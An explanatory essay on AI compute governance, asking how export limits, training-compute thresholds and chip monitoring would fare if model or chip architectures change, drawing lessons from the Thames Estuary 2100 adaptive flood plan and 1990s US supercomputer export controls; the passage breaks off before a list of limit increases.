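# Designing AI hardware governance that holds up if the dominant architecture changes

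## What limits on AI chips and training compute assume

AI hardware governance, or compute governance, tries to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the chips it runs on and how much computation it uses. The United States has already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union attaches extra legal duties to AI models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Researchers have proposed stronger versions, in which inspectors would monitor data centres or chips would report how they are used.

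Limits on AI chips and training compute were designed for developers who gather thousands of specialised chips in one place and spend weeks or months training a single large model on them. If developers found another way to build AI, some of these limits would stop working, though not all at once.

### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" can mean the computation that goes into training or running an AI model, or the hardware that supplies it. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip,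 which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Both units appear in law and are easy to confuse. Training thresholds are set in FLOP, while limits on chips and clusters are mostly set in FLOP per second.

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. For a language model, the data is text cut into word fragments called tokens. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives many answers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimated that most AI compute was already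 going to inference.

A short formula gives the training compute of a "dense" model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models (2020)* derived this estimate, in which the six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four because it has to calculate the effects of both the parameters and the inputs, as the derivation in *CWM (2025)* shows.

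Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a convenient test, since it is dense and Meta published the figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)*. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A single A100 at top speed would need nearly 4,000 years to perform that many, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

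The rule is approximate because it leaves out the usually small amount of computation needed to relate each token to the rest of the text. For the model in *Apertus (2025)*, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the developers estimated 6.74 × 10^24. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson (2026)*, which describes a model of this type, counts only the active parameters when checking the model's compute against the European limit.

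In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts this kind of calculation but also lets providers instead multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. It allows an error of 30%. The second method works for any model, whereas the "six times" rule describes one family of models.

### Why regulators reach for compute

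Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make a capable model. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Their owner can refuse to let others use them, and two people cannot use the same processing power at the same time. Regulators can count chips and look up their speeds. Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power.

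AI chips also come from only a few firms. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depended on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, could build. According to the research group Epoch AI, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. They used only about 12% of advanced logic production, so the tightest bottleneck that year was in memory and packaging. Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

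### Three families of control and what each is for

The American export rules of October 2022 barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and restricted the equipment for making them. The rules aim to keep a lead, above all a military one, over a rival. They succeed even if the rival keeps making progress, as long as that progress is slower than it would have been without them.

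*Duties triggered by training compute.* These rules aim to spot risky models. The European rule is one example. Another was a US executive order of October 2023, which made developers report models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should bring a model to a regulator's attention, and that tests of its capabilities should then determine which precautions it needs. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test.

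*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms for monitoring chips or data centres by how ready they are. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody has systematically tried it against users who disguise their work. A meter inside the chip that counts FLOP is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it, plus another 4 years before enough chips carry it.

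Monitoring can support export limits and reporting duties, but its most demanding use is to make a halt possible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states ban training above a set amount of compute, gather all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres and check on one another. The proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) set the threshold for such a ban anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

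Whether a control still works after a technical change depends on which of these objectives it serves. Suppose a new technique cuts the compute needed for some capability to a tenth. Under an export limit, the rival can now reach that capability, but the country with more chips can use the technique too and may well stay ahead. A reporting threshold starts to miss models it was meant to catch. The regulator can lower it, but then more developers have to file reports. A halt could fail completely, because one dangerous model is enough to defeat it. Training that model might have taken 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that running it takes only a few, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

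### Four assumptions the controls share

Different as they are, the controls rest on much the same picture of AI development. Four assumptions matter most:

1. Capability follows training compute.
2. Frontier training needs a large cluster of chips in one place.
3. The controlled chips have no close substitute.
4. The compute required for a given capability falls slowly.

Not every control depends on all four assumptions. A good substitute for Nvidia's chips would defeat an export limit, for example, but a reporting duty could still work as long as developers count their FLOP honestly.

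The link between capability and training compute has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers add compute, data and parameters together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Improving a model after its main training run weakens the link further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, a common method, usually costs about 1% as much as the original run.

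Limits on training compute assume large clusters because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, which is far easier when they are in the same building. This assumption is built into the 2023 executive order, which counted a cluster as reportable only if it was in a single data centre and had very fast internal links. Methods that need less communication now allow some training across separate sites, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* leaves open how far these methods can keep up with the frontier.

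Large-scale AI can already run on chip designs other than Nvidia's. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts their combined capacity at the equivalent of almost 4 million Nvidia H100 chips. This does not by itself weaken American export controls, since Google is an American company.

The last assumption looks the weakest. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a fixed compute threshold would be 27 times too high after three years.

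### Four changes that would break them

"Architecture" has two meanings here. A *model architecture* is the way an AI model's parameters connect and the calculations they perform. The dominant one is the transformer. A *chip architecture* is the design of a processor. Processors range from general-purpose CPUs to chips built for a single kind of task. The GPU, originally a graphics chip and now the standard AI processor, falls in between. Model and chip architectures can change separately, and changes in each threaten different controls.

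An *efficiency jump* is a sudden fall in the compute needed for a given capability, without any change in the basic design of the model or chip. It violates the assumption that the compute needed falls slowly. If the jump is large enough, it also violates the assumption that training requires a large cluster, because a small, unmonitored group of chips would be enough.

A *new model architecture* may bring the same kind of saving, and Barnett treats ordinary progress and a new paradigm as two ends of one spectrum. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* attributes 88% of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. That figure rests on an extrapolation that is sensitive to how the LSTM scales. Both changes improved efficiency more when developers used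 more compute. A successor to the transformer might therefore show little advantage in small experiments but a large one at the frontier, which would make early warning difficult. The "six times" rule for counting compute also need not hold for a new architecture.

A *new chip architecture* could weaken the assumption about substitutes. Export rules define the chips they cover by performance figures, and a processor of a different design might do AI work well while scoring low on those figures. Operation counts could also become a misleading measure of a model's capability. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a chip that does the same job with a larger number of less precise operations would raise a model's official compute without making the model more capable.

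*More reliance on inference* means getting better results from a finished model by letting it work longer, through extended reasoning or many attempts at the same problem. This makes training compute a weaker guide to capability. *Beyond Training (2026)* describes present compute governance as governance of training, and a training threshold misses whatever a model gains in use. Chip limits work better here because inference also needs chips. Barnett adds that if dangerous capabilities took a great deal of inference, they might appear only on large clusters, which monitors would already be watching.

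### Deep uncertainty

Nobody can say with confidence which of these changes will come, or when. Planners use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. All three conditions apply to AI hardware policy. Sara Hooker has argued that the evidence does not support a stable relationship between training compute and capability, and Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship is good enough for a first filter. Published rates of efficiency gain differ twentyfold, which leaves little basis for agreeing on probabilities. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival will also value a given future differently from one that wants to be able to stop AI development.

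More research may narrow some of this, but waiting for it is also risky, because widely distributed hardware is hard to collect again and a published technique is almost impossible to withdraw. Barnett warns that governments may be unable to tell when restraint is no longer feasible.

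## Robust decision making and adaptive pathways, as used in the Thames flood plan

People can assess how a policy would fare in a possible future even if they disagree about how likely that future is. Planners who deal with floods, water supply and climate have built two methods on this idea. In robust decision making, they test a policy in many simulated futures to find out where it fails. In adaptive pathways, they plan a sequence of policies and decide in advance what should prompt a move from one to the next. England's Environment Agency has run an adaptive plan for the Thames estuary since 2012, so there is now some record of how such a plan works when new information is unfavorable.

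### Robust decision making

Robust decision making comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has long advised the US military. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, some RAND analysts challenged the colleagues who ran its combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models to predict. In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes offered a partial answer by arguing that a model that cannot forecast may still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

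An analysis begins with four lists. The *uncertainties* are factors that affect the outcome but are outside the decision-makers' control. The *policy levers* are the actions open to them. The *relationships* connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually in a computer model, and the *measures of success* are the criteria for judging those results. For a limit on AI chip exports, the uncertainties would include how fast algorithms improve, and one measure of success might be the size of a country's lead over its rival.

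The analysts then run every candidate policy through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each a combination of values for the uncertain quantities. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate this with a study that David Robalino and Lempert published in 2000 on whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. The model contained many energy users who chose between cleaner and dirtier technologies, knew little about the new ones, and learned from each other's experience. Thirty of its inputs were uncertain. A search algorithm looked for the most varied set of futures that still fitted the evidence, and produced 1,611 of them. All reproduced events from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

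To compare policies across such different futures, analysts often use *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available in the same future:

R(s, f) = max over s′ of u(s′, f) − u(s, f)

Here u(s, f) is the result of policy s in future f, and s′ runs over all the candidate policies. A regret of zero means no other candidate would have done better. Lempert, Popper and Bankes call a policy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of plausible futures, though Mogensen and Thorstad found no rule in that work for how small the regret must be.

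Suppose a town has to choose between a low and a high flood wall. It scores each from 0 to 100, counting both the cost of the wall and the damage from floods. These invented scores have the regret in brackets:

| | Small rise in sea level | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 90 (0) | 70 (0) | 20 (40) |
| High wall | 70 (20) | 65 (5) | 60 (0) |

If the town can tolerate a regret of up to 20, the high wall is acceptable in all three futures and the low wall in only two. So the high wall is more robust, even though the low wall does better in two of the three futures. A planner who trusted a forecast of 50%, 40% and 10% for the three futures would choose the low wall, which has an expected score of 75, compared with 67 for the high wall.

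Thousands of simulated futures are too many to compare in a table, so analysts next use *scenario discovery* to look for conditions that the failures share. They commonly use the Patient Rule Induction Method, an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every simulated future and has one dimension for each uncertain quantity. It then repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side of the box, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures inside. The final box might show that the policy fails if sea level rises more than 80 cm and repairs cost twice the estimate.

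Analysts judge such a description by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and its density, the share of futures inside the box that are failures. If a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box holds 150 futures of which 120 are failures, the box's coverage is 60% and its density is 80%. More peeling tends to raise density but lower coverage, so a person has to decide where to stop.

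In the carbon study, combining the tax with a subsidy could work better than the tax alone if energy users had widely varying preferences, and if either clean technology became much cheaper as it spread or users learned from adopting it. People who disagree about climate policy can at least debate whether those conditions hold.

Finally, the analysts revise the policy to address the failures they found, search the whole range of futures for counterexamples, and run the tests again. The revised policy often has one part that takes effect now and another that takes effect only after a signal. Adaptive pathways is mostly a method for organising the second part.

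### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat published the method in 2013 under the name "dynamic adaptive policy pathways". For each policy, planners work out a tipping point, the condition beyond which the policy would no longer meet its objective. A sea wall's tipping point might be 40 cm of sea-level rise, so the wall would last a century if the sea rises 4 mm a year, and 40 years if it rises 10 mm a year. Planners who disagree about the climate can therefore agree on the tipping point and disagree only about when the sea will reach it.

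A *pathways map* resembles a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point, with interchanges to the policies that could replace it, and a pathway is one route across the map. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones. For example, a town that allows houses on the only site for a future flood barrier could no longer build the barrier.

Planners then choose *signposts*, the quantities they will watch, and for each signpost a *trigger*, the value at which they start to prepare the next policy. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point because design, permission and construction all take time:

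trigger = tipping point − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose a sea wall can cope with 40 cm of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace. If the sea is rising 4 mm a year, it will rise another 12 cm during the work, so the trigger for starting should be 28 cm. If the rise speeds up to 10 mm a year, the trigger must be 10 cm, and a town that had set its trigger at 28 cm would start building decades too late.

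### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

About 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property depend on the estuary's tidal defences, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade. The best known of these defences is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Upstream of the Barrier, walls and embankments keep out ordinary high tides, and the Agency closes the gates when it expects a tide to overtop these walls and embankments. Downstream, the walls have to be higher because the Barrier does not shield them from storm tides.

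The plan depends on two tipping points. The first is a standard of protection. The Barrier is currently high enough to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but rising sea levels will reduce that protection. The second is a limit of 50 closures a year on average, which London could reach without any flooding. Each closure takes time away from maintenance, so a Barrier that closed more often would become less reliable.

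Mean sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, rose by about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018. The rise averaged 1.4 mm a year over that period, but has averaged 3.6 mm a year since 1990. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), sea level could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher of the UK's 2018 climate projections. The Environment Agency adopted the highest rate in those projections for its ten-year review.

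The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) set out four broad options for the estuary: improve the existing defences, store tidal water on the marshes, build a new barrier, or build one with locks so that ships could pass while it was closed. The Agency has since divided these into seven, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes them and the order of the work. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains which dates changed in the plan's first full revision.

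| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |
| Have a barrier with locks working | none | 2120 |

The Agency has already fixed the height that each defence must reach at each stage, and a change in the projections alters only the date by which the defence must reach it. The Agency can also put off expensive work until it is fairly sure of needing it. For example, it cannot justify the cost of a barrier with locks on current projections, but it expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses in 2040.

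To keep its options open, the Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. Its areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at one site and 7 at another.

The Environment Agency monitors ten groups of indicators as signposts. Some are physical, such as sea level, river flows, erosion and the condition of the walls. Others cover the number of Barrier closures, the people and property at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. The Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a review of the indicators every five years, to give early warning, and an update of the plan every ten. The Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that some indicators also show whether the estuary is changing in ways the planners had not expected, in which case they may need to reconsider the types of work they chose.

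### What the reviews changed

The biggest change in the 2023 revision was to move the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* (Brand and Haigh) describes the model behind this change. It simulates many possible sequences of tides, storm surges and river flows, and counts how often the Barrier would have to close in each. The deadline moved because sea-level projections were higher and because high tides peak in some years as part of a natural cycle, which would concentrate closures in those years. The Agency can also use the tool to check what happens if flood forecasting improves less than hoped.

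Three other corrections had more to do with lead times than with the sea, because the planners had overestimated how quickly they could act. The Agency cut the plan's middle phase from 35 years to 15 before publishing the final version, after consultation and a closer look at how early work on the Barrier would have to start. The 2023 revision moved the decision on the Barrier ten years earlier to leave time for planning and approval, and raised the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

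The review also changed which options the Agency favoured. In 2012 it favoured two, upgrading the Barrier where it stands or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become so similar that the Agency kept all of them open.

Even a simple signpost can be hard to interpret. By 18 February in the very wet winter of 2013–14, the Barrier had closed 43 times in a year, but only five of those closures were for tidal flooding. The other 38 held back the tide so that a swollen river could drain (Carbon Brief, 2014). The year's total reached 50. A planner who treated that number as a trigger would have rushed into rebuilding London's defences because of one wet winter. The Environment Agency's limit is an average over years, which guards against this but also makes a real change slower to show. The Agency also has some control over the count.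 It intends to stop using the Barrier for smaller river floods, which will reduce the number of closures and prolong the Barrier's life.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, instead of in 2070. Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes this to the Barrier being used more often than the Agency had anticipated. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports an expected cost of at least £20 billion. According to Insurance Business's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, construction could take up to 30 years, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035.

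If those figures are right, the plan's 2040 decision date is too late. With 30 years of construction, a barrier due in 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one due in 2050 needed a decision by 2020. The monitoring worked in that officials learned of the problem decades before any flood. But the plan assumed that its decision date would leave enough time to build, which now looks doubtful even for a hazard that people have measured for over a century.

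### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the decision rule usually paired with robust decision making. Under this rule, which they call *robust satisficing*, the policy to choose is the one that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough.

The alternative they have in mind is the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change, which is to make one's best guess at the probabilities and then maximise expected value. But a policy that is best on that guess can be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. That seems a good reason to care about robustness, though it is harder to define robustness without bringing the probabilities back in.

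Saying that one policy works in more futures than another requires counting futures, and counting gives each future a weight. Treating the 1,611 futures of the carbon study alike looks a lot like giving each a probability of 1 in 1,611, which the method was meant to avoid. An analyst might instead count the probability distributions under which a policy has an acceptable expected result. But if the weights on those distributions are themselves probabilities, the distributions average out to a single distribution. For example, someone who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 30% chance of flooding will make the same decisions as someone who thinks the chance is 20%.

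Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. On one view, the right response to vague evidence is to hold a set of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. Weights on the members of that set are then not probabilities of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, and they note that writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", as though there were a correct one to find. The suggestion also doesn't help an analysis that counts futures directly, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

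Proponents can give a more practical reply. In a 2006 paper, Lempert and colleagues said that their method does not determine the best strategy but leaves decision-makers with a few key trade-offs to consider. Much of the objection does not apply if the method claims only this. A finding such as "this policy fails if the sea rises more than 80 cm" depends far less on how the analysts sampled their futures than a finding such as "this policy works in 85% of futures", and findings of the second kind deserve suspicion.

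It is also unclear why a planner should settle for a policy that is merely good enough. Simon's reason was that searching for a better option takes time and effort, but here the candidates are already laid out for comparison. A careless version of the good-enough rule would even allow a policy that does worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad propose treating robustness as a minimum requirement and choosing on other grounds among the policies that meet it.

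They find a better defence of robust satisficing in voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter. If 60% favour a mix of tax and subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone, the mix wins. But if there are two versions of the mix with slightly different subsidies, and the 60% split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this by letting each voter back every option it finds acceptable. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, whereas counting how often each policy comes first splits the vote.

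The defence fails when acceptability is judged by regret, because an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the town with the two walls considers a third option, an evacuation scheme that scores 95, 88 and 0. This raises the best score in the first two futures, so the high wall's regrets become 25, 23 and 0. The high wall is now acceptable in only one future and the low wall is still acceptable in two, so the low wall overtakes it even though neither wall has changed. With a fixed pass mark of 50 points, the high wall would have stayed ahead.

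Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard to regret, which compares a policy with its alternatives. They prefer it especially when the danger is a catastrophe, because a catastrophe is just as bad when no policy could have prevented it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret, arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. For AI hardware, the better standard probably depends on the aim of the control. An export limit is supposed to preserve a lead, so comparing it with the alternatives makes sense. A halt on dangerous training either holds or it doesn't, so a fixed standard suits it better, even if every other policy would have failed by more.

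Mogensen and Thorstad think the strongest obstacle to the rule is that approval voting, even if it beats first-past-the-post, may still lose to other voting systems, most of which don't use a "good enough" threshold. They also note that the methods are too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear. The Thames plan does not yet provide one, since its first deadline for raising defences is 2040.

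### Rivals respond and the sea does not

Unlike the sea in the Environment Agency's flood plan, AI developers and rival states change their behaviour in response to policy, so a control helps to bring about its own tipping point. An export limit gives the country it targets a reason to design its own chips, and a training-compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

Robust decision making can still be used, because its models can include such reactions. The energy users in the carbon study responded to taxes and subsidies, and the method grew out of military planning, where there is always an opponent. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, argues for using it in national security. He writes that prediction fails there when officials most need it, because the choices are many, the systems are complex, and the data are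 thin or disputed. He would also have "red teams", groups whose job is to attack a plan, work inside the planning process so that doubts come up before the end.

Unlike the energy users in the carbon study, who were not trying to defeat the tax, a rival will look for the conditions in which a policy fails. Scenario discovery identifies those same conditions. A policy that fails in 5% of simulated futures may be certain to fail if the rival can bring about one of those futures. The share of futures in which a policy works therefore means little unless analysts separate what nobody controls, such as the limit on how far algorithms can improve, from what the rival decides, such as whether to smuggle chips or hide a data centre. It is safer to assume the worst case for the rival's decisions.

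Signposts are also harder to trust for AI than for flooding. No one can manipulate the tide at Southend, but a developer that benefits from a low reading can under-report its compute, and a government can keep its best chips secret, so the most useful signposts for AI will be ones that are hard to fake.

The Thames plan's fixed heights do not carry over to AI either. Engineers know how high a wall must be to hold back a given tide, so the Agency has to revise only its dates. The relationship between the compute used to train an AI model and what the model can do is disputed and has been changing, so a regulator would have to revise its compute thresholds as well as its dates.

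AI also changes much faster than the sea level. At the recent rate, the sea rises by about 2 cm in the five years between Thames reviews. In that time, even the slowest efficiency trend that Barnett cites would cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 243. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips are five and a half to eight years away. By then, the compute needed would have fallen roughly 420-fold to 6,600-fold at that same slowest rate. Governments that wait for clear evidence before they start developing such meters will almost certainly get them too late for the threshold they had in mind.

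AI hardware governance can still adopt the plan's practice of recording, for each control, the condition that would defeat it and the time needed to replace it. This doesn't require a forecast, and neither does preparing an alternative early, as the Environment Agency does when it secures land for barriers it may never build.

The methods have barely reached AI governance. A series of forum posts on decision-making under deep uncertainty proposed using them there. A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, reported finding no computational exploratory modelling (running a model through many futures without treating any as the forecast) in the field. Climate policy remains the standard teaching case. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, demonstrates robust decision making with carbon taxes and technology subsidies, a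 quarter of a century after the original study.

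## Supercomputer export limits in the 1990s

Hardware controls have already faced one change of architecture. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of powerful computers based on their calculated speed. The limit dated from a time when a supercomputer was a single large, expensive machine. Within a few years buyers could reach similar speeds by linking ordinary computers, and between 1993 and 2002 the government raised the limit almost a thousandfold.

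### What the limit measured

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computer sales to communist countries. Personal computers then became too numerous to track, so in 1985 the US began lifting controls on them and concentrated on supercomputers. Japan was the other main supplier, and from 1984 the two countries coordinated their exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold, counting any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more as a supercomputer.

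MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of composite theoretical performance. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) describe the formula for this measure in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government. It started from the rate at which each processing unit could work, then adjusted for the length of the numbers the unit handled and, to a lesser extent, for how fast data moved inside the machine. The formula counted whole-number arithmetic as well as floating-point operations, but one MTOPS was roughly a million FLOP per second. Because the formula used only the hardware's specifications, an export official could rate a computer without running any software on it.

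This suited the vector supercomputers made by firms such as Cray. A vector processor carries out the same operation on many numbers with a single instruction, which is useful for simulating airflow or a nuclear explosion. Buyers wanted these machines for their arithmetic, so arithmetic speed was a reasonable guide to their military value. They were also easy to track. A supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, often needed special cooling and power, and came straight from the manufacturer, whose engineers returned regularly to service it.

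The formula left out memory size and gave little weight to the links between processors. These gaps mattered less when one cabinet did all the computing.

### Controlled speed from uncontrolled parts

By the early 1990s the microprocessors in office workstations were catching up with the processors in older supercomputers, and manufacturers began putting several into one machine. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics computer cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. Customers could upgrade such machines themselves by plugging in more boards, so a manufacturer might sell a small, unrestricted version and never learn that the customer had expanded it.

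Clustering made the limits even harder to enforce, because a buyer could connect separate workstations over an ordinary office network and coordinate them with free software from the internet. Goodman and colleagues observed that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable part, and most clusters had no controllable part.

India had a particular reason to try this approach. Its weather bureau received a Cray in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building their own machines from processors sold on the open market. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, whose 64 processors had a combined peak of 1.5 billion FLOP per second, or roughly 1,500 MTOPS, nearly eight times the limit then in force.

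Clusters of workstations could not always replace a supercomputer, because the networks connecting them had 10 to 100 times less bandwidth and 10 to 100 times more latency than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on problems that divide into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on weather prediction, where the pieces constantly exchange results. Goodman and colleagues therefore gave clusters little weight in deciding what could still be controlled in 1995.

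Five years later that was harder to justify. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, described clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the export limit for China and Russia was 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically. That was less of an obstacle in countries with plentiful, cheap skilled labour.

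### A test for whether a control is worth keeping

Goodman and colleagues argued that export limits on computers rest on three premises: some important military uses require a very powerful computer, some hostile country is able to pursue those uses, and computers that powerful have features that make them possible to control. The first and third premises can be used to choose the limit, or to find that no limit makes sense.

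The *lower bound* is the performance a hostile country can get whatever the exporting country does. It is the speed of the best computer that can no longer be controlled or the best computer the hostile country already has, whichever is faster. A limit below this bound burdens exporters without denying anyone much. The *upper bound* is the lowest performance above the lower bound that an important use requires. A limit above the upper bound would allow exports of computers capable of that use. A control is worth keeping only while the upper bound is higher than the lower bound.

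To judge which computers were uncontrollable, Goodman and colleagues looked at a machine's size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the maker had sold and whether dealers sold it. Companies' estimates of how many units they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. As a rule of thumb, Goodman and colleagues treated a model in this market as uncontrollable two years after it first shipped.

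For 1995, this gave a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS. Many military uses already needed less than that, including the basic computing for nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. The next important group, which included developing acoustic sensors and processing certain radar images, needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS. The government could therefore set a useful limit anywhere between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A limit at the bottom of that range would soon be out of date, while one at 7,000 would last longer and leave very few additional military uses uncontrolled.

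But the gap was closing. The authors expected the lower bound to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, so a limit of 7,000 would fall below it within two years. Another group of uses, including military weather forecasting, started at 10,000, but the authors expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. After that, only more demanding uses could justify the control. The authors thought some would appear, mostly in military operations, where a computer has to fit in a ship or aircraft and give answers immediately.

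These figures were uncertain. The study had to be done in about three months, and if computers became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, limits between 5,000 and 7,000 would start going out of date in 1996. The study also assumed that other countries needed as much computing as American scientists did, although scientists with poor hardware sometimes find better algorithms. Because of these problems, it recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

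### The limit rises

In January 1996 the government set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in about 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000, well below what Goodman and colleagues thought could be controlled. Exporters had to determine for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. In 1997 several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

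The government did not announce another increase until July 1999, even though its own study had expected the 7,000 limit to fail in 1997. After that the limit rose quickly. These were the main steps, as given by Goodman and colleagues for the early years, by GAO for most of the later ones, and by the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) for the increase to 85,000:

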